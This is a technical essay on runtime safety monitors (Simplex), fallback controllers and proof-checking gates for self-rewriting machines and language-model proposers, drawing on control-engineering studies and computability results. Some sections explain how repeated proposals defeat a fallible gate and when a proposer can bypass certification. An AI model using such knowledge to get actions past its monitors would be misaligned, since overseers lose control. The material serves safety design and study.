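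When the networks directly controlled three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Mehmood and colleagues set Black-Box Simplex to require 1,500 feet, and the smallest separation with it was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, two collided when the networks were in direct control, while Black-Box Simplex kept all of them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

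In the four-aircraft case, Black-Box Simplex improved performance. The networks were safe on their own, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which meant large detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their direct routes.

These simulations test the switching logic but not the accuracy of its predictions, because the monitor used the same model of flight that generated the results. The monitor could also be too slow. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the middle of the circle. The system would stay safe by following its stored plan, but the advanced controller would often have to hand over control just because the check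 was slow.

### Retraining behind the monitor

In the original Simplex design, once the fallback took over, it stayed in control until someone switched the advanced controller back on. Phan and colleagues automated the return, and their design also retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. During this time, the network continues to propose actions. Their design simulates the result of each one and retrains the network with a large penalty for any action that would lead to an unrecoverable state. The network regains control when the system is well away from the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts that the network would not trigger the fallback again soon.

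They ran the rover 10,000 times from random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs, which led to 70,974 updates of the network. They then tested successive versions of the network without the fallback on the same 1,000 starting points:

| Updates | Runs that reached an unrecoverable action | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
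| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining improved both safety and performance, and it helped more than ordinary training on 3 million further samples did. But even the final network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, so it still needed the monitor. In the runs that ran out of time, the rover did nothing that would have triggered the fallback, but it did not reach its target either, much like the planner that never leaves its charger.

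The second study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't remove insulin once it's given. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to act before blood sugar falls too far. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network so that it would make mistakes. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one never did.

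This result is less impressive than it looks because the network began with so much room for improvement. The safety constraint also covers only low blood sugar. Turning off the pump doesn't prevent high blood sugar, which the network learns to avoid only through its reward.

The training method also matters, because a network may never learn to avoid mistakes that a monitor corrects without penalty. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network with a monitor. One replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained the network on its own action, with a penalty. All 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action after the first kind of training, and none did after the second.

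### Isolation and several fallbacks

Recent work has focused on making Simplex practical for neural networks on real machines. The safety proof assumes that the advanced controller cannot interfere with the monitor or the fallback, but neural networks usually run on large software packages that are vulnerable to attack and unpredictable in their timing. Nesti and colleagues put the network and its operating system in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another. A *hypervisor*, a small program that divides one computer's hardware between virtual machines, keeps them apart. On the pendulum, the network cannot directly access the sensors or motor. It can only suggest commands, and the monitor can switch to the fallback if a command is late.

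But the guarantee for this pendulum is incomplete. The monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they left out the prediction to save time and relied on their ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable set. The problem never occurred in their tests.

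Jäger and colleagues used several fallbacks to reduce the performance lost to caution. The monitor accepts an action if *any* of them could recover from the result. Their delivery robot has a slow fallback that can recover from more states and a fast one that usually gets back to the path sooner. The slow one can begin a recovery and hand over to the fast one once that is safe. The recoverable set also depends on how sharply the path bends, so the monitor accounts for only the bends ahead instead of the sharpest bend anywhere.

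In 1,000 simulated runs, the fast fallback alone took over when the robot was on average 0.392 metres from its path. With both fallbacks available, the average distance rose to 0.439 metres, giving the advanced controller about 12% more room. The robot never exceeded the 1-metre limit.

The same rule failed on the physical robot. The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip, and when the monitor looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11 metres from its path. Looking 10 periods ahead was enough for either fallback alone, but the version with both still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. At 15 periods, every version stayed within 0.7 metres. Looking further ahead also made the monitor switch earlier, which removed some of the room that the second fallback had gained. Jäger and colleagues chose the number of periods by experiment,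 so the physical robot's safety depended on testing as well as proof.

They then used the system with a neural network that had learned to drive from a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, with a lookahead of 12 periods, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the fallback took over briefly about once per run.

### Frequent software changes on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used a safety system of this general kind to test AI agents on the X-62A, an experimental aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft's "safety trip system" lets the team update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

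*X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, from Calspan, a contractor on the project, explains that the aircraft can disengage the experimental system if it detects unsafe commands. A safety pilot is always on board and can do the same. The flights are good evidence that a team can change software quickly with a safety system in place, which was Sha's original purpose. They are weaker evidence that an automatic monitor is enough on its own, because the pilot could also intervene.

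### A check on each action or a proof for each rewrite?

A Simplex monitor needs only one proof, which covers every program that will ever run behind it, whereas a safety-proof gate needs a new proof for every program it accepts. Each of the rover's 70,974 updates changed the network's parameters and was therefore a rewrite, but none of them needed a proof. If each had needed a proof that took 100 minutes, as long as the analysis of Jäger's fallback, the proofs would have taken more than 13 years. This is only an indication of scale, because the systems are different.

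Applying the same method to a self-rewriting machine is an inference from control engineering. The machine could use any heuristic to rewrite its planner, as long as the planner could affect the outside world only through the monitor and could not alter the monitor, the fallback or their data. Something would still have to enforce that separation, such as a hypervisor, as in Nesti's design, or a proof about the new code.

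The monitor has to run for as long as the machine does, whereas a proof about a rewrite is finished before the new code starts. The checks can take little computing time. Jäger's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per check on average and 4.1 at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds. At 20 checks a second, that average adds up to less than a minute of computing a day. But for Black-Box Simplex with 15 aircraft, the checks could take longer than the time available.

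A monitor can also accept programs that a gate must refuse, including those with no safety proof. The delivery robot in the corridor could have a planner that behaves well on every ordinary day but would send the robot too far from its charger after some unusual sequence of orders. A sound gate must reject this planner because it has no safety proof. A monitor lets the planner run and sends the robot home if the unusual sequence occurs.

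But the accepted planner may then perform badly. If it keeps proposing forbidden steps, it will keep triggering the fallback, and the robot may spend much of its day returning home. Code proved safe at rewrite time is safe by itself, so nothing has to interrupt it.

The most restrictive condition is that a fallback must exist. A rover can brake and an aircraft can circle, but *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical failure may change how the machine responds, and the original design may then no longer work. Other actions leave nothing to fall back on. For example, once a program has published a private document, no later action can make it private again. A monitor can still block the publication, but only if it can detect that the document is private.

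## When can an unproven heuristic choose freely among admitted rewrites?

The safety proof for a Simplex monitor uses no facts about the advanced controller, so engineers can replace that controller as often as they like. A safety-proof gate should give the proposer of rewrites the same freedom. The proposer may try thousands of candidates, learn from each refusal and install whichever accepted rewrite scores best on its own unproven measure. This freedom is harmless if the gate would accept no unsafe rewrite. A low error rate on each candidate isn't enough, because a proposer that tries thousands could still find an unsafe one that the gate accepts.

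*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for control systems in which an unverified program, such as a language model, proposes actions and a gate controls which ones the system may carry out. The paper is an early draft, but its main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

### How retrying defeats a reliable test

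Suppose a test has a false-acceptance rate of 5%, meaning that it accepts any given unsafe action with probability 0.05. Every available action is unsafe, and the test's errors on different actions are independent. The proposer submits one action after another, and the system carries out the first one that passes. The test correctly refuses *k* actions in a row with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the probability that an unsafe action gets through is

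$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

This is 0.05 for one attempt, 0.40 for 10 and 0.92 for 50. The proposer only has to try again after a refusal, as many planners and language-model systems normally do. It doesn't have to be hostile or know how the test works.

The risk grows more slowly if the errors tend to occur together. If the test is wrong about all the candidates or none of them, retrying makes no difference and the probability stays at 0.05. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and the probability is 0.05 × *k*, which reaches 1 after 20 attempts. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that an error rate for each candidate is not an error rate for the whole search, not that retrying always increases the risk.

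Usually some candidates are safe, and the risk then depends on what fraction are. Suppose the test accepts every safe candidate and 5% of the unsafe ones. If 10% of a proposer's candidates are safe, the test accepts 100 safe ones and 45 unsafe ones out of every 1,000, so the first accepted candidate is unsafe with probability 45/145, or about 31%. If only 1% are safe, the probability with the same test is about 83%.

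*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a general formula for this kind of selection. For a given task, more attempts raise the chance that the test accepts an answer, but they cannot raise the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a related pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, more were wrong on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

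An obvious fix is to make each test stricter. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that the probability of accepting any bad candidate during a run is at most the sum of the error rates of all the tests, including those that end in a refusal. An error rate of 0.1% per test therefore keeps this probability to at most 5% over 50 candidates. One way to reach that rate is to repeat each test and take the majority verdict. If a bad candidate passes a single trial with probability at most 1/3, and the trials are independent, Lu's formula shows that 125 trials per candidate are enough.

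But repeated trials are often not independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so another judge will often make the same mistake. The repair also requires either a limit on the number of tests or an error rate that keeps falling, and a machine that goes on rewriting itself has no natural limit.

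### Certifying the whole set

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify a set of actions and let the proposer choose freely within it. They call an action *viable* in the current state if it respects the safety constraints and leaves the fallback able to take over. Let *V*(*x*) be the set of viable actions in state *x*, and let *Â* be the set that the gate certifies. The failure that matters is that *Â* contains at least one action that is not viable:

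$$B = \{\hat{A} \not\subseteq V(x)\}$$

If the gate's test has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting each of 50 unsafe candidates to *Â*, the probability of *B*, that at least one is admitted, is 0.92. Retrying doesn't create this risk, because it only helps the proposer find an unsafe candidate that the gate would admit anyway.

The theorem requires a *no-bypass* assumption. The system carries out a proposed action if it is in *Â* and otherwise uses the fallback, and the proposer has no other way to act. Nothing the proposer supplies may weaken the certification either. Letting the proposer remove actions from *Â* is harmless, but skipping the check whenever the proposer reports high confidence is not, because a bad proposer could always report it.

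Under this assumption and a technical condition on the sets, the highest probability with which any proposer can get a nonviable action carried out at a given step is exactly the probability of *B*. The proof has two halves:

- If the system carries out a nonviable proposal, that proposal was in *Â*, so *B* has occurred. No proposer can therefore exceed the probability of *B*.
- Imagine a proposer that knows the true state and the contents of *Â*. Whenever *B* occurs, it picks a nonviable action from *Â*, and the gate lets it through. This proposer reaches the probability of *B*, so no lower bound could hold for every proposer.

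Wan and colleagues then extend the result to a run of *T* steps:

$$P(\text{any violation}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

Here *ᾱₜ* is an upper limit on the probability of *B* at step *t*, whatever has happened before, and *η* is the probability that the safety case made at design time is wrong, for example because the fallback does not work as its designers proved it would. If the safety case is right and no certified set contains a mistake, then at every step the system either takes a viable action or hands control to a working fallback. A violation therefore requires an error in the safety case or in at least one certified set, and the probability of at least one such error is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities.

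The bound doesn't depend on the proposer. Engineers could retrain the proposer, or replace it with a hostile one halfway through the run, and the bound would be the same, though a poor proposer would reduce performance.

The certified set is necessary for a guarantee about the gate's decisions that holds for every possible proposer. The theorem does not show that a system needs a certified set to be safe, because a nonviable action lacks a guarantee but may do no harm.

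If the gate has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, the bound becomes

$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

*Γ* is the probability that the true state is ever outside the gate's estimated region, and *εₜ* is the probability that the certification goes wrong at step *t* even if that region is correct. If the gate uses a deterministic calculation and certifies only actions that are viable in every state in the region, each *εₜ* is zero and the total is *Γ* + *η*. Simplex is a special case in which the monitor has the exact state, so the total is just *η*.

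The region must be correct for all the measurements together. If a robot has 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% confidence interval, the probability that all 13 intervals are correct is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

### From actions to rewrites

Wan and colleagues deal only with actions, so applying this theorem to a self-rewriting machine is an inference. The viable options are then the rewrites that preserve the safety invariant, and the certified set contains every rewrite that has a valid safety proof. The fallback is to refuse the rewrite and keep running the current code, which has already passed the gate.

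The axioms and rules of logic determine in advance which rewrites have valid safety proofs. The gate checks one rewrite at a time without listing this set, and the proposer may supply the proof. Repeated attempts cannot add a rewrite to the set, because an invalid proof fails every time. If the logic is sound and the axioms are true, every rewrite in the set is safe. The error rate for each candidate is then zero, so the chance of admitting an unsafe rewrite in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ = 0, whereas with a 5% error rate that chance grows with each attempt.

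If the axioms might be false, retrying can increase the risk of accepting an unsafe rewrite, but only up to the probability that they are false. Suppose there is a 1% probability that the axioms misdescribe the machine. Every proof relies on the same axioms, so the probability of accepting an unsafe rewrite is at most 1%, whether the proposer makes 10 attempts or 10 million. A longer search makes the proposer more likely to find a rewrite that exploits a false axiom, so the actual risk may rise towards 1%. The risk from a possible bug in the proof checker is limited in the same way.

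An experiment by Lu shows that the proposer has little effect on what an exact gate accepts. The task was to repair small programs with up to eight true-or-false inputs by changing their logical operators. A checker compared each candidate's output with the required output for every possible combination of inputs. A blind proposer tried candidates in a fixed order. A guided proposer used the same order, but each time the checker reported a combination on which a candidate had failed, the proposer skipped all later candidates that would fail on it.

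In the largest set of tasks, the blind proposer needed 1,094 checks on average and the guided one needed 10.42. Both solved all 2,187 solvable tasks and found the same program for each. Guidance cut the number of checks by a factor of about 100 without changing which programs could pass. Both proposers were simple search procedures, not learned models. Lu also warns that a sound test for admitting self-modifying code is a separate requirement, and that checking the code's syntax does not meet it.

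### What a gate cannot observe

A gate that refuses everything is sound, so a useful gate must also accept some safe options. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any gate can do both when its information is incomplete. Suppose an action is safe in state *x* but unsafe in state *x′*, and define three quantities:

- *α* is the highest permitted probability that the certified set contains something unsafe when the state is *x′*.
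- *β* is the highest permitted probability that the gate leaves the action out when the state is *x*, where it is safe.
- *δ* measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that *x* and *x′* give to any event the gate could observe. It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

The theorem is

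$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

The gate certifies the action in *x′* with probability at most *α*. By the definition of *δ*, it certifies the action in *x* with probability at most *α* + *δ*. But it is supposed to do so with probability at least 1 − *β*, so 1 − *β* is at most *α* + *δ*.

For example, the delivery robot with a charger at the end of its corridor may take a step outward from distance 6 if it has 9 units of charge, but not if it has 7. Suppose its battery gauge is so noisy that *δ* is only 0.3 for these two states. If the designer allows an error rate *α* of 0.01 at 7 units, then *β* must be at least 0.69, so the gate has to refuse the step at least 69% of the time when the robot has 9 units. To reduce these unnecessary refusals to 5% with the same *α*, the robot would need a gauge with a *δ* of at least 0.94.

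Wan and colleagues stress that a system can still be safe when its gate can't distinguish between two states. The designer may be able to prove that the dangerous state never arises. Alternatively, the gate can certify only actions that are safe in both states, such as a step towards the charger, using the fallback if there are none.

The same limit should apply to rewrites, though this is again an inference. If the machine's measurements cannot show whether its corridor has the thick carpet that doubles the energy each step takes, a sound gate must reject a planner that keeps only *b* ≥ *x* and require *b* ≥ 2*x*, even if the floor is bare.

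### A million rewrites through a fallible gate

A gate that sometimes makes mistakes could try to limit the total risk by becoming stricter as rewrites accumulate. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates the tradeoff this creates for a *classifier*, a gate that predicts whether a change is safe from certain features of it. At step *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability *δₙ* and a safe change with probability TPR*ₙ*, its true positive rate. Scrivens requires the sum of all the *δₙ* to be finite, which limits the expected number of unsafe acceptances, and the sum of all the TPR*ₙ* to be infinite, so that the machine never stops improving.

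These requirements conflict if safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any group of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. The gate then satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

This *β* is an exponent, not a refusal rate. Both *C* and *β* depend on the overlap. The bound comes from applying Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, to the ratio between the probability of a set of features among safe changes and its probability among unsafe ones. If *δₙ* falls at least as fast as 1/*nᵖ* for some *p* > 1 and the overlap is large enough, the sum of the true positive rates is also finite, so the gate eventually accepts almost nothing. The argument fails for some schedules in which *δₙ* falls more slowly, so Scrivens also gives a limit for finite runs.

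For this limit, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two normal distributions whose means are Δ standard deviations apart. Over *N* steps with a total risk budget *B*, the best that any classifier can do is

$$N \cdot \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 1 and *B* = 1, this gives:

| Steps | Unsafe changes accepted per step, at most | Safe changes accepted per step, at best | Total over the run |
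|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87.2 |

Scrivens compares the total of about 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies safety. The second figure comes from assuming that the verifier accepts half of all changes, not from a theorem about long runs.

Both totals are sums of acceptance rates, so they equal the number of accepted safe changes only if every proposal is safe. A budget of 1 is also generous, because if every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one during the run. Most importantly, Scrivens calls these totals "utility", although they count acceptances rather than gains, and 87 large improvements could be worth more than 500,000 tiny ones.

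The formula also assumes that Δ stays constant throughout the run. This is doubtful for a self-improving system, whose proposals may change as it learns. A proposer could learn to suggest mostly safe changes, or unsafe ones that look increasingly safe.

Overlap does occur in the companion experiments, however. The trained classifier that let through 37% of unsafe changes to the obstacle-avoiding robot accepted only 42% of the safe ones, Scrivens reports. About 79% of the changes it accepted were therefore unsafe, compared with 81% without a gate.

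### The verifier that accepts only small changes

Scrivens's verifier checks how large a change is. It starts from a controller that has passed a full safety check on a list of scenarios. The margin *m* is the closest that the robot came to an obstacle in any of them. A *Lipschitz constant* *L* limits how much a change in the controller's parameters can alter the robot's path: if the parameters move by a distance *d*, the path shifts by at most *L* × *d*. The verifier accepts any change that keeps the parameters within a distance

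$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

of the checked controller. The path then shifts by less than *m*, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in those scenarios. The accepted region is a ball around the checked controller, and testing whether a change lies inside it takes very little computation.

The ball can be very small. For a controller with 240 parameters, the margin was 0.326 and the Lipschitz constant 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. With the usual size of random change in these experiments, the verifier would be expected to accept fewer than one change in a million steps, well below the classifier's limit of 87 for the same number of steps. Scrivens therefore made the changes about 30 times smaller, so that the verifier would accept about half of them. The limit of 87 is optimistic, because the separations that Scrivens measured on three standard simulated robots were below 0.1. With a separation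 of Δ = 0.09, the formula gives a limit of less than 2.

Improvement within one ball is also limited. In one experiment, the verifier accepted 200 small steps chosen to improve the 240-parameter controller, and performance rose by 2.95%. To go further, the machine must run another full safety check at a new point and draw a new ball around it. Ten balls in succession raised performance by 10.4%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007. Here, improvement brought the robot closer to the obstacles and left less room for further changes. On a simulated arm with no obstacles to avoid, both the margin and the radius grew.

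When Scrivens added obstacles for the arm, the verifier accepted no unsafe changes in four of five runs and 6 in 400 checks in the fifth. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constants in this experiment from sampled changes, which may explain the errors. If the true constant is higher than the estimate, the ball is too large and the proof does not apply. The constants Scrivens proved for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters gave much smaller balls.

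The test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. Scrivens trained 147,456 added parameters and defined a change as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after training. All 50 changes sampled inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The reported true positive rate of 0.352 is 50/(50 + 92), so it depends on how many changes Scrivens sampled inside and outside the ball. If the sample had included 100 safe changes from inside the ball instead of 50, the rate would have been 0.52.

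This test defines safety by perplexity, which has little to do with harm. Perplexity could have doubled from 16.3 before a change counted as unsafe, but the accepted changes had almost no effect, raising it by at most about 0.05 inside the ball.

A larger experiment shows how much the method depends on its full safety checks. Scrivens trained part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, for 200 steps. The verifier accepted 158 steps because they stayed inside the current ball, and the other 42 required a new check with 10 test prompts. The model passed all 42 checks. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end by that standard. A ball extends the result of a safety check to nearby models, even when the check has missed a problem.

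The ball verifier is also a rule that sorts changes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so Scrivens draws too sharp a contrast in concluding that self-improving systems need verification rather than classification. The verifier avoids the limit on classifiers because it uses all the parameters, and in the space of all parameters a region around the checked controller contains no unsafe changes, which makes the overlap assumption false there. A classifier with the same information could in principle learn to accept the same region. The limit comes from what the gate can distinguish, as in Wan and colleagues' theorem on partial observation, although a proof also gives a reason to trust the boundary.

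Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints. Their theory assumes continuous parameters, and Scrivens notes that it may not apply to discrete changes. Program code is discrete, and changing one character can completely alter what a program does, so a small edit is not necessarily safe. A safety-proof gate for code would have to rely on invariants such as *b* ≥ *x*, which can hold after a complete rewrite of the planner. Scrivens's acceptance figures therefore don't show how many useful rewrites such a gate would accept.

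## Which improvements become reachable, and which stay out of reach?

In theory, a safety-proof gate can let a machine reach every safe behaviour if the gate is allowed to put a monitor around new code and the safety constraint meets four conditions. The gate can't accept every safe program, but most improvements lie in what a program does, and a different program that the gate accepts can do the same thing.

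### A candidate that is safe only if the gate refuses it

By Rice's theorem, a gate that always reaches a verdict and never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. Moser and colleagues show how to construct a program that defeats such a gate, though their gate checks for improvement instead of safety. In their Theorem 1, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The machine's present program *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate *q* runs the gate's code on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, and its output depends on the verdict:

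$$\varphi_q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate refuses } q \end{cases}$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate refuses *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement and is incomplete. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If a randomized gate had an error rate of at most 1/3 on every candidate, simulating all its possible coin flips and taking the more probable verdict would give a gate that is always right, which Theorem 1 rules out.

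The same construction works against a safety gate, although this is an inference from the proof. Let *q* be a planner for the delivery robot that first runs the gate on itself. If the gate rejects *q*, the robot stays at the charger. If the gate accepts *q*, the robot walks outward until its battery is empty. A sound gate must therefore reject *q*, even though *q* is safe once rejected because the robot never leaves the charger.

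A gate that requires proof of safety rejects infinitely many safe programs. A procedure can list all the unsafe programs by simulating every program for longer and longer and recording each one that breaks the constraint. If another procedure could list all the safe ones, anyone could determine whether a program was safe by waiting to see which list it appeared on, and Rice's theorem rules that out. But a procedure can list everything the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs, so that list must leave out some safe programs. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, someone could complete the list by adding them by hand. Moser and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that a gate requiring proof of improvement rejects infinitely many improvements.

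Moser and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that an easier task is also impossible in general. Instead of judging every candidate, the machine only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and it may read the code that generates the list. For the proof, they construct a list whose first candidate outputs 0 if the search procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Every other entry is the present program. If the procedure picks the first candidate, that candidate is not an improvement. Otherwise, the procedure has missed the only improvement on the list.

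Theorem 3 recovers the guarantee for a search that scores each program only on its first *T* steps, considers only *B* candidates and limits the time for generating each one. The search can then simulate everything within these limits. The self-referential candidate now scores 0, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps. But the guarantee covers only the limited score, and a program that does well for *T* steps may do badly afterwards.

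Theorem 2 also requires the procedure to return one of the proposals unchanged. Dropping this requirement makes a big difference for safety, because a violation happens at a particular step and the gate can return the proposal with added code that blocks that step.

### Putting a monitor around any program

Let *P* be any program, and let *M*(*P*) be *P* running inside a Simplex monitor, with no other way to act.

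*M*(*P*) is safe whatever *P* does. The proof is the induction behind Simplex.

Suppose the monitor's check is exact, meaning that it refuses an action only if nothing could keep the system safe afterwards. Then if *P* is already safe, *M*(*P*) also takes the same actions as *P*, apart from delay. If the monitor did refuse one of *P*'s actions, *P* running alone would have taken the same actions up to the first refusal and reached the same state. It would then take the refused action and could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, which contradicts the assumption that *P* is safe. The monitor therefore never refuses any of *P*'s actions.

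The delivery robot's check is exact. If its charge *b* is less than its distance *x* from the charger, no planner can get it home, so a safe planner never proposes an action that would make *b* less than *x*.

One general proof therefore lets the gate accept *M*(*P*) for every *P*. Suppose a planner delivers parcels and, in the background, searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. If it finds one, the robot will walk outward until its battery is empty. The planner is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a sound gate must refuse it until someone proves the conjecture. But the gate can accept the same planner inside a monitor immediately, without that proof. The monitor leaves the robot's deliveries unchanged if the conjecture is true and sends the robot home in time if it is false.

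Incompleteness therefore leads the gate to refuse some safe programs, but for each one the gate can accept another program that takes the same actions, so no safe behaviour is out of reach.

The self-referential planner also stops being a problem. Suppose it runs the gate on *M*(*q*), its own monitored version, and walks outward if the gate accepts. The gate accepts and the planner walks outward, but the monitor turns the robot round while it still has enough charge, so the gate's verdict was correct.

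Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), express the two halves of this argument as conditions on a procedure *R* that rewrites other programs before they run:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(R(P)) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Safe}(P) \Rightarrow P \approx R(P)$$

The symbol ≈ means that the two programs are equivalent in some chosen sense, which may allow extra computing steps. For example, one constraint is that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of its memory, which represent the boot sector of a disk. This constraint is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever write to those cells. But a rewriter can enforce it on every program by adding code that simulates the program one step ahead, for every input it might read next, and stops the program before it writes to a forbidden cell.

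### Four conditions for a monitor

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and the one it is about to take. For example, it can enforce "never send a message after reading a file" just by recording whether the program has read a file.

Even some safety properties are beyond a monitor. Four conditions have to hold for the argument about *M*(*P*).

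The monitor must be able to compute an exact answer for each action with the memory it has. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values. The monitor has to store that sum, which can grow without limit.

To enforce a constraint, a monitor must control the actions that could break it. Suppose no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the time has passed. But a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop time. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, stopping the program would be enough.

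There must be a safe alternative to the refused action. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce the rule that a program must never terminate.

Finally, the check must come early enough, and the system must tolerate the delay. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the declaration was false, two programs may use the resource at once, and a monitor that waits for the forbidden use acts too late. To act in time, the monitor would have to refuse the false declaration, which requires predicting whether the program will ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

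The delivery robot meets all four conditions if its axioms are true. The monitor compares two numbers, it controls the motors, the robot can go home, and the comparison takes much less time than a step.

### Why no wrapper can guarantee higher utility

A similar wrapper for the utility-proof gate would have to turn any program into one that raises expected utility, without changing the behaviour of programs that already do so.

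Trying out a new program can lower utility even if the robot can switch back. Suppose the robot has 100 days left and its present planner delivers 4 parcels a day, or 400 in total. A wrapper tries a new planner and switches back after the first day with fewer than 4 deliveries. If the new planner delivers only 2 parcels a day, the total is 2 + 99 × 4 = 398, so the trial has lowered utility. The wrapper can detect a worse planner only after deliveries have been lost, whereas a safety monitor acts before any harm is done.

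The wrapper can also discard a good planner. The planner that groups parcels delivers an average of 5 a day, but on one day in four it delivers only 2. If the days are independent, the wrapper has a 94% chance of discarding it within ten days.

A more sophisticated wrapper can't solve the problem in general. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the requirement that a program halt on at least one input. A simple utility function extends this result to utility, although that step is an inference. Suppose a machine receives one random request, with every possible request having a nonzero probability, and gets 1 unit of utility if it ever answers. Its present program answers nothing, so its utility is 0. A new program raises expected utility if and only if it answers at least one request.

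Suppose that a wrapper *W* could guarantee this while preserving the behaviour of every program that already answers something. We could then find out whether any program *P* ever answers a request, which no algorithm can decide:

1. Build a program *P′* that receives a number *i* together with a request. It runs *P* on the request for *i* steps and answers if *P* has answered by then. Otherwise it runs forever. *P′* answers something if and only if *P* does.
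2. The wrapped program *W*(*P′*) must answer something. Run it on all possible inputs for longer and longer until it does, and call that input (*j*, *σ*).
3. Run *P* on the request *σ* for *j* steps. If it answers, the question is settled.
4. If it doesn't answer, *P′* doesn't answer (*j*, *σ*) either, so *W* must have changed the behaviour of *P′*. It may do that only if *P′* answers nothing, so *P* never answers anything.

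*W* cannot exist, because it would let us decide an undecidable question. A wrapper could raise utility by always returning one fixed program known to be better than the present one, but it would discard anything else the proposer discovered.

### What remains out of reach

Monitors can't enforce requirements that something good eventually happens. Schneider describes a monitor for an online seller that, once a customer has paid, blocks every action except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

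Secrecy is also difficult, because a program leaks a secret if its behaviour depends on the secret, and no single execution shows that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as sending no messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Changing the program in other ways sometimes works better. Hamlen and colleagues consider a secret file whose existence must not affect what a program does. A monitor cannot enforce this, but a rewriter can, by removing the file from every directory listing the program requests. If the program would have ignored the file anyway, its behaviour doesn't change.

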